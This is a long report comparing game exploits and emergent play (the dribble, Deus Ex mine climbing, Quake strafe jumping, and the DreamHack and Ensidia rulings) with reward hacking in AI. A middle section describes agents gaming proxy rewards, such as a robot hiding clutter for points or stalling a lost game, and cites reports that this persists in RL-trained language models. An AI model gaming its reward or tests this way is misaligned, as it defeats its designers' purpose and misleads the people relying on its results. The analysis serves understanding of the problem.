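# Emergent Gameplay, Exploits and Reward Hacking: Judging Strategies Nobody Intended

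## What designers mean by emergent play, bugs and exploits, and what AI researchers mean by reward hacking

Players often find ways to win that a game's designers did not plan. AI systems that learn by playing games, or by doing other tasks for a score, also find unintended strategies. Game designers call the ones they welcome "emergent gameplay" and the ones they condemn "exploits". AI researchers call the ones they condemn "reward hacking". In both fields, it is hard to say what separates welcome strategies from unwelcome ones.

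The dribble in basketball is an old and harmless example. James Naismith, an instructor at a college in Springfield, Massachusetts, wrote the game's thirteen rules in December 1891. The third, reprinted in Springfield College's *Where Basketball was Invented*, forbids running with the ball and requires a player to throw it from where he caught it. None mentions dribbling. In *Changes in the Game*, a chapter of his 1941 book on the sport, Naismith explained that a player guarded too closely to pass would deliberately roll or bounce the ball away and try to get it back. Players soon saw that they could control the ball this way, and by 1896 people called Yale's style the dribble game. Canvas's *Emergence*, a lesson from an online game design course, says that no rule prevented a player from passing to himself. That is a fair summary, though it omits the close guarding that, in Naismith's account,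 led players to try it.

The rule-makers kept the dribble but restricted it. An 1898 clause let a dribbler touch the ball with both hands only once. (Some later histories have dribbling become legal only in 1901, which does not fit Naismith's dates.) A 1901 rule barred the dribbler from shooting, and the college game dropped that rule in 1908. The rule-makers restricted the overhead dribble more. Players ran down the floor juggling the ball a few inches above one hand, which looked so much like running with it that a new rule made them bat it higher than their heads, and by the time Naismith wrote, they could bat it only once.

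### Emergent gameplay

The Canvas lesson describes emergence as simple mechanics (the rules) with complex dynamics (the play that results). One of its examples is chess openings. Chess has six kinds of piece and a handful of special moves, and repeated play has produced a stock of standard openings that appear nowhere in the rules. A working definition on the trade site Game Developer emphasizes intent, saying that the mechanics let players create strategies beyond the mechanics' original purpose.

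Neither definition requires the result to be good. The game scholar Jesper Juul reports in *The Open and the Closed* that Harvey Smith, then a designer at the studio Ion Storm, used "emergence" in 2001 for anything designers had failed to predict, desirable or undesirable. Another scholar, Soler-Adillon, objects that people also use the word for games that merely offer a large space of possibilities, and would reserve it for cases where something new or self-organising appears.

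The Canvas lesson has a good example of the undesirable kind, from the *Grand Theft Auto* series. Bystanders fight back against a player who hurts them, and a badly damaged car explodes and hurts everyone nearby. Both rules work as written, but when a player crashes near a crowd and crawls out of the wreck barely alive, the crowd kills him because the program treats them as victims of his attack.

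People use "emergent" loosely, so this report defines two terms. An unintended strategy is any way of succeeding that the makers of a game or task did not plan, and the term implies no judgment of the strategy. Emergent gameplay is a narrower term for play that arises from the rules interacting, that the designers did not plan, and that people accept as part of the game.

### Bugs, glitches and exploits

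A bug is a fault that makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend. A glitch is the visible effect of a bug during play. Usage varies a good deal. Backus (2025), in *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games*, notes that people often confuse the two words. She defines a bug as an error behind the scenes, but says a glitch can happen when all the game's systems are working as intended, as when one object slides through another. In this report, the sliding is the glitch and the fault in the code that allows it is the bug.

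Many bugs can't be exploited because they are of no use to players. *We'll Fix It in Post* (2021), a study of the notes that studios publish with game updates, mentions one in the online game *Warframe*. Players who fell off the starting platform of one test could not complete it. The studio announced a fix in August 2019 and again, in identical words, in September, so the first attempt had presumably failed.

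"Exploit" refers to what somebody does with a bug or a gap in the rules. While "bug" describes a program, calling something an exploit implies that the advantage is unfair or unwanted. Backus retells an example from the scholar J. Švelch's 2015 study of two games from the publisher EA, *Dead Space 3* and *Mass Effect 3*. Both games sold upgrades for real money, and in both, players found glitches that gave them similar benefits for free. EA called one glitch a cheat and the other a feature. According to Backus, EA treated them differently because the first gave its advantage at once, while the second still took time and effort, so the instant upgrades on sale kept their appeal. An engineer could learn from the code exactly how each glitch worked, but not which one EA considered a cheat.

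Players disagree about this as well. Some hold that any such advantage over another player is cheating. Others, in Backus's account, reply that it can't be cheating because they are using what is already in the game without changing it. This argument works only if the rules of the game are whatever the program allows.

### Coded, stated and unwritten rules

The philosopher Bernard Suits pointed out that the rules of chess permit fewer ways of moving a knight than are possible. Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman quote him at the start of *Defining Rules*, a chapter of their textbook *Rules of Play*. On a wooden chessboard, a player can physically put the knight anywhere, but most of those placements are illegal. A chess program blocks illegal moves, and after enough hours with such programs, it is natural for a player to assume that whatever the machine accepts is allowed.

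In *The Rule Book*, Stenros and Montola (2024) resist that assumption. They sort the constraints on play into five categories, three of which matter most here: formal rules, which people state explicitly; social rules, the shared norms that guide play; and material rules, which are built into the equipment, including software. Their example of material rules is the arcade game *Pong*. Its instructions told players to insert a coin, that the ball would serve automatically, and that they should avoid missing it. The other rules were built into the machine. They also take up the scholar Olli Leino's proposal to call the rules in code "conditions" instead, since players form their own idea of what the rules should be, and the program may not match it.

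Coded rules are what the program allows, stated rules are what the rulebook or instructions say, and unwritten rules are what participants take for granted. These can conflict even in tic-tac-toe. Sniderman, in *Unwritten Rules* (1999), imagines a player who sees that his opponent will win on the next move, whatever he does, and so never moves. Suppose they are playing on a computer program that has no clock. The coded rules allow him to wait forever. The stated rules require players to take turns and mark empty squares, but set no time limit. The unwritten rules forbid waiting forever, and anybody who seriously tried it would look childish and would probably not get another game.

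Sniderman shows why writing down the missing rule only leads to new disagreements. If players must move within a "reasonable" time, they can argue over what is reasonable. If the limit is fixed, they can argue over whether the clock runs while somebody answers the telephone, and no list of such interruptions could be complete. If a program enforces a twenty-second limit, the opposite problem arises, because a player who leaves to answer the phone loses the game even though most friends playing at a kitchen table would have waited.

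### The common test and the five questions

The usual distinction between good and bad unintended strategies is that an emergent strategy is unforeseen but permitted by the rules, while an exploit breaks the rules as their makers intended them.

Try it on the dribble. Naismith told players to throw the ball from the spot where they caught it, and a player who bounces it ahead of him does release it from that spot, so the dribble is within the rules. But the point of the rule was to stop players running with the ball, and a good dribbler gets himself and the ball down the floor together at a run. On that reading the dribble breaks the rule as intended. The test returns both verdicts. (Naismith himself, whose intention it was, thought the mature dribble wonderful to watch and insisted that the game's principles had never changed.)

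The trouble is that the test runs several questions together. "Unforeseen" does little to separate the two sides, since designers fail to foresee most exploits too. "The rules" might be coded, stated or unwritten. "As intended" brings in the purpose of the game without saying so. Nothing in the sentence mentions bugs, or who decides. It is easier to ask the questions one at a time:

1. Was the strategy foreseen?
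2. Does it break a stated or unwritten rule?
3. Does it depend on a bug?
4. Does it defeat the purpose of the game or task?
5. Has someone with authority allowed or forbidden it?

This list is this reference's own way of sorting cases. Neither game designers nor AI researchers use it as a standard, and the answers do not add up to a score. The list is useful because its questions can have different answers for the same case.

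Whether designers foresee a strategy, for instance, can change while the strategy stays the same. According to the Canvas lesson, the first "combos" in fighting games, chains of attacks that leave an opponent no time to recover, were an accident that players discovered well after release. Designers of later games could include them deliberately.

A strategy can also defeat a game's purpose without breaking a stated rule or involving a bug. Naismith meant basketball to avoid the roughness of football. But an early rule gave an out-of-bounds ball to whoever touched it first, so players dived into spectators and gymnasium equipment to reach it. Once, when the ball landed in a balcony and one team jammed the narrow stairs, two of their opponents lifted a teammate up the outside to fetch it.

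Even people who know a game well can disagree about whether a strategy breaks an unwritten rule. In 1901 someone asked the editor of the official basketball guide whether any rule, "stated or implied", limited how long a team could hold on to the ball. He replied that there was none. Crowds later booed teams for doing it anyway, but Naismith thought the defenders were to blame because they would not come out and try to take the ball.

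Disputes of this sort are settled, if at all, by a ruling from someone with authority over the game or task, such as a designer, an organiser or an evaluator. Sniderman gives the example of a fire alarm during a chess tournament. The rulebook probably does not cover whether the minutes outside count against the players whose clocks were running, so a person has to decide, using notions of fairness and practicality that nobody has fully written down. Rulings also go out of date. For example, a college basketball player was not allowed to dribble and then shoot in 1905, but was in 1909.

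### Agents, rewards and reward hacking

AI researchers met the same problem through a training method called reinforcement learning. An AI system, called the agent, acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a computer system. At each step the agent receives some information about the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's actions are more or less random at first. Training adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The goal is a high total reward over the whole attempt, so an action that reduces reward now can still be worthwhile if it leads to more later. The method does not require the agent to enjoy the reward or to know what it is for.

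*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, illustrates the method with a household robot. The robot gets positive reward for actions that bring a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The reward is even simpler in chess, where a win can count as +1 and winning is more or less the intended goal.

The tidiness of a house is harder to express as a number. The owner wants everything to be where it belongs, but no sensor measures that directly. The designers might instead reward the robot for reducing visible clutter. This is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for something the designers want but have not measured.

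Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot earns 1 point for each object that disappears from its camera's view and loses 0.01 points for every second it takes. Carrying an object to the right cupboard takes 30 seconds and earns 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 points. Pushing it under the table takes 5 seconds and earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points. With ten objects on the floor, putting them all away correctly earns 7 points and hiding them all earns 9.5. If the robot happens to find the second method during training, the training will strengthen it, because it scores higher and the score is the only measure available. Dharna and colleagues describe this failure, in which a robot stows things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

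Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is earning reward or a high score in a way that doesn't serve the designers' purpose. Dharna and colleagues distinguish two forms. In one, the agent meets the literal terms of the task without solving it as the designers wanted, like the robot with the table. In the other, it breaks through constraints the designers believed the environment imposed. The first roughly corresponds to exploiting a gap in the rules, and the second to exploiting a bug.

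Like "exploit", "reward hacking" expresses a judgement, since somebody has to decide what the purpose was and that the agent failed to serve it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward, whether or not it serves that purpose. It has produced both a move in the board game Go that professionals now study and a boat in a racing game that piled up points without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues make the general point that the same optimisation drives both the breakthroughs and the pathological exploits.

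### Why the game designer's test may not carry over

Reward hacking resembles exploiting, but the designers' test for exploits is hard to apply to it because the test depends on unwritten rules. Human players bring many such rules to any game, mostly without noticing. They know roughly how long a turn should take and when a joke has gone too far, and they have some idea of what the designer wanted. The test refers to rules "as intended", which assumes that the player could have worked out the intention.

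A reinforcement-learning agent trained from scratch learns only from the program and the reward. Such an agent might play in the tic-tac-toe program without a clock, with the option to wait and a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while the game continues. In a lost position, every move leads to −1, while waiting keeps the total at 0. Training will therefore favour waiting forever, which Sniderman thought childish in a person. It is odd to call the agent childish or a cheat, because the designers took an unwritten rule for granted and no part of the training contained it.

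Language models are different because they first learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, including rulebooks, players' arguments about cheating and, quite possibly, essays on unwritten rules. Many can explain what is wrong with refusing to move at tic-tac-toe. But developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics and programming among other things, where a numerical reward again determines which behaviour is strengthened. Dharna and colleagues argue that the old failures persist in these models and that greater ability can make those failures worse. Experiments can test how far the rules in the training text still govern a model's behaviour after this second stage, but they cannot settle alone whether breaking a rule it can recite should count against a model as it would against a person.

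## Mine climbing in Deus Ex and rocket jumping in Quake: tricks that designers kept or rejected

In 2000 Ion Storm released *Deus Ex*, a game of spying and shooting in which players usually have several ways past an obstacle. One of their tools is the proximity mine, an explosive that sticks to walls. In his 2001 talk *The Future of Game Design*, Smith, the game's lead designer, described how players used these mines to climb. The mines are solid, so players can stand on them. A player hops onto one mine, fixes a second a bit higher and hops onto that, then reaches back for the first and places it higher still. Two mines are enough to climb any wall in the game, including the walls that keep players inside a level.

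Rocket jumping, in id Software's shooter *Quake* (1996), is quicker than mine climbing. A rocket's explosion pushes anyone near it, including the player who fired it, so a player who jumps while firing at the floor goes much higher than usual. The blast also costs him some health. According to id co-founder John Romero, whose account appears in The Ringer (2018), the studio had not intended the trick, but left it in after a programmer named John Cash found it by accident.

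Neither trick depends on a bug. Ion Storm meant mines to stick to walls, solid objects to bear a player's weight, and players to be able to pick their mines up again. id meant explosions to push players. In *What is Strafe Jumping?*, Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin trace rocket jumping to an unexpected combination of rules that id had written deliberately, and the same description fits mine climbing. id kept rocket jumping and later designed levels around it, while Smith said his team might have capped the height of a mine climb if they had known about it.

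### Desirable and undesirable emergence

Smith mostly argued in his talk for letting players surprise designers. In older games, he explained, a programmer had to list everything a bullet could break. In the games he wanted to make, a bullet has properties such as heat or ballistic damage, and general rules determine how each kind of object reacts to them. Designers don't have to plan what happens when a bullet hits a potted plant, but this also means that many other interactions occur that nobody has considered. Smith called the good results desirable emergence and the bad ones undesirable emergence, and mine climbing was his example of the bad kind.

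One of his good examples comes from the same game. One type of enemy soldier explodes when he dies, which the designers intended to discourage players from fighting him at close range. But the explosion is an ordinary one that damages anything nearby. Testers, and later fans, learned to lead the soldier to a locked safe before killing him, so that the blast opened it and they saved their lockpicks. The team had not foreseen this, and Smith said they were delighted.

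The exploding soldier also gets a player past an obstacle without using the usual method, so that can't be the objection to mine climbing. Smith complained that climbers escaped "our carefully predefined boundaries". The difference is probably scale. A safe is one obstacle in a level, and the player needs a particular soldier within reach of it, whereas mines work on every wall. A designer who places guards and events along the routes through a level assumes that players will take one of those routes, but a climber doesn't have to. Juul, in his 2002 paper on emergence, also says that the trick broke the structure of many levels.

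Smith still had mixed feelings. In the same passage, he praised the players' ingenuity and the flexibility of the system. He also knew that blocking players can frustrate them. At one point in *Deus Ex*, the plot required an alarm to go off in a research laboratory, so the designers made it unavoidable, even for a player who had spent most of the game becoming an expert at defeating security systems. Players felt robbed. A height limit on mines might have annoyed them in the same way, because they couldn't have worked out from the rest of the game why a mine would stick at two metres but not at four.

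Later accounts are more positive. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Warren Spector on Deus Ex, 20 years on*, an interview with the game's director, describes breaking *Deus Ex* as one of its joys and mentions the mine ladders among the things players discovered over the years. Spector recalls that the team expected players to get out of bounds, and placed crates outside the edges of maps so that they could climb back. He adds that the game proved more robust than the team had any right to expect, and credits luck. Smith spoke a year after release, when he was thinking about what the next game should prevent, but by the time of Spector's interview it was clear that the ladders had done *Deus Ex* little harm.

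A very similar trick in *Wildfire*, a two-dimensional stealth game, got the opposite ruling from the start. Players can freeze a guard into a solid block of ice. The developer, Dan Hindes, told PC Gamer for *When bugs become features* that he had assumed players would freeze living guards. But the game treated dead guards the same way, and players could already carry bodies to hide them. One player froze a corpse, threw another on top and froze that too, making a staircase to places Hindes had not meant anyone to reach. Hindes decided to support the staircase because he had made *Wildfire* to explore this kind of play, although he says that doing so adds a great deal of development time. Smith shared most of that aim, but he also had boundaries to protect.

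### Juul's objection to the word

Juul thought that "emergence" was the wrong word for mine climbing, desirable or not. In the technical senses he surveys in *The Open and the Closed*, something is emergent when it is more than the sum of its parts, or when the only way to derive it from the parts is to run the system and see. Anyone who knows that mines are solid and stick to walls can derive mine climbing in a minute. He therefore sorts what people call emergence in games into three types:

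- Rule interaction, where a few rules combine in an obvious way. Mine climbing and rocket jumping both belong here, and Juul says that this type is not really emergence.
- Combination, the sheer variety of situations and sessions that a game's rules make possible.
- Emergent strategies, which a reader of the rules could not immediately deduce. One example is the teamwork that the shooter *Counter-Strike* requires, and another is the advantage of hunting in groups in the online game *EverQuest*.

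Smith's own definition leads to much the same result. He defined emergence as an event that nobody could simply have inferred from a system's rules. His example was a streetlamp that switches on when a sensor detects darkness. The light attracts crickets, their bodies eventually cover the sensor, and the lamp stays on all day. Mine climbing is simpler than that. But Smith's examples also used the word more loosely, for any surprise, and Juul criticizes that usage.

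Juul's argument is weak because it relies on the word "easily". The designers of *Deus Ex* wrote its rules and testers played it for months, but none of them derived the mine ladder before the game shipped. Soler-Adillon, in *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*, finds the same difficulty in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. One starting pattern takes 1,103 steps to settle, far too many for anyone to follow mentally, while an expert might manage another that takes 16. How hard a result is to derive depends partly on who is deriving it, and a trick looks far more obvious once somebody has explained it.

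Juul's second objection is to using designers' foresight as a test of emergence. To learn whether the designers had failed to predict mine climbing, a critic would have to find out what Smith or Spector understood at the time. Juul calls this a version of the intentional fallacy, literary critics' term for the mistaken idea that understanding a work means working out what its author meant. He would rather examine the game. He writes that a designer may well fail to predict an emergent property, but that this failure does not make it emergent.

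This is right as a point about definitions, as rocket jumping shows. Speed Demos Archive quotes an interview with Cash from when id was making *Quake II*. He said that players could still rocket-jump in the new game and that the level designers were keeping it in mind. If a strategy were emergent only when it surprised the designers, the same jump would be emergent in *Quake* but not in *Quake II*.

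Foresight does matter to a designer deciding what to patch, because nobody has checked an unforeseen strategy against the rest of the game. Soler-Adillon, borrowing from the theorist Peter Cariani, describes novelty as relative to a model. An observer writes down the states a system can be in and how it moves between them, and anything that does not fit is new. If the model is the designer's, the designer either adds the new strategy to it or has a reason to change the game until the strategy no longer works. Surprise is a reason to examine a strategy, but it isn't enough to decide whether to patch it.

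It is sometimes possible to tell that a designer foresaw a trick without knowing the designer's history. Spector's crates are outside the walls in the game itself, so any player who gets that far can see that somebody expected players to reach them.

### Combos, skiing and strafe jumping

In Capcom's *Street Fighter II* (1991), an ordinary punch or kick takes one button press, while a special move takes a sequence of stick movements followed by a button. Special moves at first failed if the player pressed the button too early, so the team made them easier by loosening the timing. As a side effect, players could perform a simple combo by landing an ordinary hit and going straight into a special move, which cut short the end of the first attack while the opponent was still reeling. Lead designer Akira Nishitani explained this on Twitter, and *Street Fighter II designer opens up about the cancelling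 'bug'* (Rose, 2013) reprinted a translation.

The team had not anticipated this, but they found it interesting, saw that it did not seem to cause any bugs, and kept it. Nishitani added that he would not call it a bug, because the team had decided during development to make it part of the game. His account contradicts the claim in the Canvas lesson on emergence that players discovered combos well after release, and he is the better witness. Game Informer's *Returning To Round One* (2022) lists both easier commands and an "all-new combo system" among the things Capcom put into the sequel, but according to Nishitani, the combo system was a by-product of the easier commands. The developers also cut a feature they had planned. According to GamesRadar's *Street Fighter 2 secrets that'll change how you see the game*, the initial design let players juggle an opponent by hitting him repeatedly in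 the air.

Skiing, in the 1998 shooter *Starsiege: Tribes*, began as a bug. Players in *Tribes* fight across hilly country with jetpacks. About halfway through development, a programmer, Dave Moore, told the lead designer, Scott Youngblood, that he had a bug and wasn't sure he wanted to fix it. If a player kept pressing the jump button while going down a hill, each jump cancelled the collision with the ground. Without friction, the player kept gaining speed and flew off the next rise faster than the jetpack alone allowed. Youngblood told The Ringer that this was "wrong" but made the game more fun, and that he declared it a feature on the spot. In *The history of Tribes, the fastest shooter in the west* (Lane, 2024), he adds that he knew at once it would change how he designed maps. He was also a keen skier who had just finished making a skiing game, which may have made him more receptive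 to the idea.

Strafe jumping, the third case, is a bug that its own programmer tried to remove. The *Quake* games limit how fast a player can run. In the source code of *Quake III Arena* (1999), which Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin reprint, the program compares this limit only with the part of the player's velocity that lies in the direction he is trying to go, not with his whole speed. If **v** is the velocity, **d** the direction he is pressing (a vector of length 1) and L the limit, the program can add at most L − **v**·**d** to his velocity in the direction **d**.

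Suppose the limit is 100. A player already running at 100 who presses straight ahead has **v**·**d** = 100, so he gains nothing. If he presses in a direction 60 degrees away from his path, **v**·**d** is 100 × cos 60° = 50, and the program can add up to 50 more. If it adds 5 in that instant, his speed becomes √(100² + 2 × 100 × 5 × 0.5 + 5²), or about 102.6, and the next addition starts from there. Friction with the ground would normally remove the extra speed, so he keeps jumping. A skilled player can reach about twice the normal speed.

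John Carmack, id's lead programmer, wanted to remove strafe jumping. In *plan 1999*, the public log of his work, Carmack (1999) called it "an exploitable bug" and wrote that players' long practice did not justify its existence. He added a quarter-second delay between landing and jumping again. His reasons were largely about taste. He thought the characters should move like action heroes, such as those Arnold Schwarzenegger plays, who don't hop down hallways. He also enjoyed matches more when people dodged.

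Players sent him hate mail, but also some reasonable messages that persuaded him one immediate jump after landing might be important. On June 27, a little over three weeks after announcing the delay, he logged a change that allowed a single quick jump without it. (Rock Paper Shotgun's *Old News* reports that he undid the delay within hours, which does not fit the log.) He had also tried correcting the arithmetic itself, but found that this made ordinary running worse. The published code still contains the corrected version, switched off, with a comment that it is the proper way "but feels bad".

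By the time the game came out, id's level designers were designing maps that used the bug. On one map, a strafe jump from a bridge reaches a powerful gun in under three seconds, while the ordinary route takes 10 to 15. *Quake Live*, a 2010 browser version, has official tutorials on the technique. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin credit the players' campaign for much of the technique's survival, though the comment in the code suggests that Carmack would have had trouble removing it cleanly anyway.

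### The reasons designers give

Fun is the most common reason given for keeping a trick. Cash said rocket jumping was so cool "you have to leave it in", and Nishitani and Youngblood said much the same of their own accidents. QDQ's *Fiddling While Quake Burns* (2017), by players who race through *Quake* as fast as possible, treats fun as almost the only test, calling an anomaly a feature if using it adds to the game and a bug otherwise. But fun doesn't separate the tricks designers kept from those they rejected very well, since climbing out of a *Deus Ex* level was evidently fun for the people who did it.

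Skill is a better reason to keep a trick, but a more awkward one. Strafe jumping and skiing take long practice, and the players who have practiced are the ones who write to the developers. One *Tribes* player told The Ringer that he had spent at least 12,000 hours on the game. This put new players at a disadvantage. Jon Chey, whose studio made a later *Tribes* game, told Lane that a beginner might kill an expert with a lucky shot in *Counter-Strike*, but not in *Tribes*. Carmack's view that practice justifies nothing is harsh, but he had a point, since people can become very good at things that make a game worse for everybody else.

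Designers also ask whether the rest of the game still matters once everyone knows the trick. Their decision depends heavily on when the trick is discovered. Skiing failed this test in *Tribes* because it made the vehicles almost pointless, but Moore found it with half the development still to go, so Youngblood could accept the loss of the vehicles and design the remaining maps for skiers. The levels of *Deus Ex* were already finished and on sale when players learned to climb with mines. Keeping even a welcome accident can take a lot of extra work. When Chey's studio built its own *Tribes* game, it had to put slopes inside the bases so that skiers would not lose their momentum at the door, and found that each level had become two, one indoors and one outdoors, which nobody had budgeted for.

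In games against other people, it matters whether opponents can respond. Youngblood held that fighting in *Tribes* depended on predicting where a flying player would land, and he criticised later games whose players can change course in mid-air. A skier is fast but follows a predictable path, so a skilled opponent can aim ahead of him. The same question arises with computer-controlled enemies. In *Deep Sixed*, a game about keeping a decrepit starship running, players recorded the mating calls of prey and played them to distract predators. The developers feared that this would make survival too easy, but PC Gamer reports that they kept it when they saw that some predators ignored the bait and that the trick gained players only a few seconds.

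Designers sometimes decide how to handle a trick based on what a fix would break. Players of the online chatroom *WizMUD* found that they could use shrinking potions to make objects enormous. An enormous object crashed the server if it touched a set of windchimes, so the developers removed the windchimes.

None of these reasons settles who should decide whether a trick stays. Nishitani's team and Youngblood each decided before anyone outside the studio had played the game. Carmack decided in public, and wrote that his personal preference "just counts a lot". QDQ holds that *Quake* is "owned" by its players. In 1998 an update to *Quake II* changed how players moved through the air, and many of them objected. Carmack defended his colleague's right to make the change, but conceded that it had not been a good one. The next day id made it optional, so whoever ran each server could decide whether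 to use it, much as competition organisers decide the penalties for glitches.

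## Glitches in tournaments, raids and speedruns: how organisers and players rule on them

An organiser who meets a disputed trick halfway through a tournament can't make it optional the way id did, because one of the two teams has to advance. A well-known example is the $250,000 *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* tournament at DreamHack Winter 2014 in Jönköping, Sweden.

### Fnatic's boost on Overpass

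In *Counter-Strike*, one team of five tries to plant a bomb and the other tries to stop it. The teams swap sides after 15 rounds, and the first to win 16 rounds takes the map. In the quarter-final, the Swedish team Fnatic and the French team LDLC had won one map each, so a third map, Overpass, decided the match.

LDLC led 13–3 after winning the first half 12–3 and the opening round of the second. Fnatic, who were now defending, then tried a new tactic. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Counter-Strike And Controversy At Dreamhack*, one player got onto an invisible surface near the defenders' starting point, where there should have been nothing to stand on, and a teammate stood on his head. The teammate, Fnatic's sniper Olof Kajbjer, could see most of the map from there, including the place where the attackers started each round. Dot Esports reports that the LDLC players he shot had no idea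 where the bullets were coming from. Fnatic won thirteen rounds in a row and took the map 16–13. Kovanen (2014), in *The biggest stories from CS:GO's DreamHack 2014 tournament*, reports that Kajbjer was up there for nearly every round.

During the match, the administrators had ruled the boost acceptable. Afterwards, Fnatic's coach admitted in an interview that the team had known about it for more than two months. This looked bad because Valve, the game's maker, asks professional teams to help it find such faults in its maps.

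LDLC protested, and the administrators deliberated for six hours. They first decided that the teams should replay the second half from 12–3. Fnatic then complained about a boost that LDLC had used, and the administrators upheld that complaint too. They finally ordered a replay of the whole map "due to texture transparency and immortal bug used by both teams", according to a DreamHack Twitter post reproduced in GosuGamers' *Dreamhack admins rule fnatic's Overpass boost illegal, fnatic retaliate* (2014). Fans were furious. By the next morning Fnatic had decided to forfeit, saying on Facebook that they were doing so out of respect for the community and the other teams. LDLC went on to win the tournament, beating Ninjas in Pyjamas in the final in overtime on Overpass.

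It is surprisingly hard to establish which rule Fnatic broke. Players call it "pixel walking" to stand on a ledge that isn't part of a map's design. Dot Esports reported that DreamHack's rules specifically outlawed this. GameSpot's *Counter-Strike eSports Team Forfeits Victory After Using Map Exploit* reported that they did not explicitly forbid it, although DreamHack had banned it at an event in summer 2013. Rock Paper Shotgun found only a 2013 rulebook, which prohibited both pixel walking and any exploit that makes textures transparent. (Textures are the images that cover walls and other surfaces, so a player for whom they turn transparent can see through things that should be solid.)

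The most likely explanation, from *Un règlement pour les régir tous* on the French site VaKarM, is that the organisers had removed the clause on pixel walking after discussions with Valve, because it was so hard to define precisely, but that both teams' boosts were still illegal because of the transparent textures. This fits a tweet that night from the LDLC player Nathan Schmitt, who said DreamHack allowed pixel walking but not seeing through textures. It also fits DreamHack's announcement, which mentions textures but not ledges.

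If so, Fnatic lost their victory over a side effect of the boost. People were outraged that a sniper could watch nearly the whole map, but no rule in force covered that. The ruling also treated the two teams alike, though none of the reports describes LDLC's boost as having nearly the same effect, and Kovanen calls it only "potentially illegal". Replaying from 12–3 would have removed the half that Fnatic's boost had decided, while replaying the whole map would also have erased LDLC's nine-round lead.

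Valve later removed the ledge from Overpass and put up a sign nearby, in German, prohibiting people from climbing over the railings.

### Ensidia and the Lich King

At DreamHack, nobody doubted that Fnatic had used the boost deliberately, but the dispute over the other famous ruling was mostly about what the players knew. In Blizzard's online game *World of Warcraft*, teams called guilds race to be the first in the world to kill each new boss. On 3 February 2010 the European guild Ensidia announced the first 25-player kill of the Lich King on Normal difficulty.

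Engadget's *Thoughts on the Ensidia ban* (2010) explains the fight, which takes place on a platform whose edges crumble away. Winged creatures called Val'kyr then pick up three players at a time, carry them towards the edge and drop them to their deaths unless the other players kill the Val'kyr first. The middle is therefore the best place to stand, but the Lich King also creates a black pool under one player's feet. The pool grows whenever somebody touches it, so a group crowded into the middle has to scatter.

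Ensidia used Saronite Bombs, explosives that players with the engineering skill can make. The bombs deal siege damage, which is meant for structures, and a bug caused this damage to restore the missing edge of the platform. The group then had more room to avoid the pool, and the Val'kyr dropped their captives onto solid floor, so the guild could ignore the Val'kyr and attack only the Lich King.

Blizzard disabled the siege damage that evening. The next day it suspended the raiders for 72 hours and removed the items and achievements they had won. It gave the offence as abusing mechanics or glitches "with intent to exploit or cheat", in a notice that Muqq, a guild member, posted and Karius (2010) copied to a German forum in *Muqq (Ensidida) wurde gebannt, hier sein Blogeintrag*. Muqq was enraged and quit the game. He thought it absurd to ban people who did not know what was causing a bug.

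The guild's members gave conflicting accounts. In the first statement, a member called Mek admitted that the bug had affected the kill. He said that the platform had rebuilt itself on every attempt and that the guild had used bombs every time, so there had been no way to identify the bombs as the cause. Muqq, Kungen and Ekyu later said that the bug had not occurred every time. They too denied knowing the cause, but their account undermines Mek's excuse. If the platform came back on only some attempts, the guild could have looked for what had changed.

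Some evidence supports the guild. Blizzard Watch's *WoW Archivist* (2017) notes that the guild's combat logs supported the claim that one of its rogues (a type of character) routinely threw bombs, and Engadget adds that serious players often did this for extra damage. But the logs can't show what he had worked out about the bombs. The evidence against the guild is thin too. Andrews (2012), in *WoW Archivist*, reports that another member said Ensidia had identified the bombs and carried on using them. The source may be an anonymous forum post. God is Geek's *Ensida Suspended For Glitching Lich King Kill* (2010) described such a post at the time and warned that nobody had shown its writer was in the guild.

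What the players knew mattered because Blizzard punished them as well as cancelling the kill, and only the punishment required anyone to be at fault. Engadget's editorial argues for cancelling the kill without settling what the guild knew. When Blizzard acted, nobody could be sure that another guild would beat the Lich King that week, and letting a guild keep a head start it had gained from a bug might have ended the race. But a suspension for "intent" implies that the players knew what they were doing. The notice gives no evidence of this and explains only that the bombs had bypassed a major part of the fight. Legally, Blizzard hardly needed evidence, since its terms let it stop anyone from playing whether or not they had broken the contract, as Engadget's *The Lawbringer* (2010) points out.

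Ensidia's members had already killed the Lich King with ten players, and they said that the bug occurred only in the 25-player version. So even on their own account, they knew that the floor was not supposed to come back, and that it helped them when it did. They could have stopped and told Blizzard without knowing the cause. They would have lost time in a race, and possibly the race itself, but they could not claim to be surprised by the standard, because according to Andrews, Blizzard had earlier given a rival guild, Exodus, the same 72-hour suspension for exploiting a bug in another boss fight, and Ensidia had been its accuser. Taking away the kill was therefore clearly fair. The suspension is more doubtful if the guild really hadn't traced the cause, though three days is a mild penalty.

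### How Blizzard separates clever play from exploits

In a blog post three years later, Ion Hazzikostas, who led the design of these fights, described how his team handled tactics it had not planned. Engadget's *Dev Watercooler* (2013) covered the post, and Starym reprints it in *Old Dev Blog on Encounter Tuning and Exploits*. Hazzikostas was answering the complaint that such decisions looked arbitrary, and his examples show that the team did not base them on whether a tactic relied on a bug.

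Players fighting a boss called Un'sok found that they could keep weakening him during a phase when he should have been immune. The developers had introduced the fault that allowed this while fixing something else. They could easily have repaired it, but they left it alone. The tactic made the end of the fight easier but the earlier phases longer and more complicated, and Hazzikostas congratulated whoever had thought of it.

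Against another boss, Gara'jal, one guild kept some trolls from earlier in the dungeon alive so that its mages could repeatedly steal a spell that made them faster. Every part of this worked as designed. Blizzard punished nobody and called the tactic creative, but changed the game so that mages could no longer steal the spell. Because one guild had already won that way, Blizzard also reduced Gara'jal's health by 5% to keep the race fair for the others.

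A different group dragged Gara'jal onto the gate of his room and attacked him from outside, where he could not hit back. Blizzard fixed the bug, took away what the group had won and suspended accounts. Hazzikostas treats it as a fixed rule that players must never get a boss stuck where they can attack it but its own abilities don't work.

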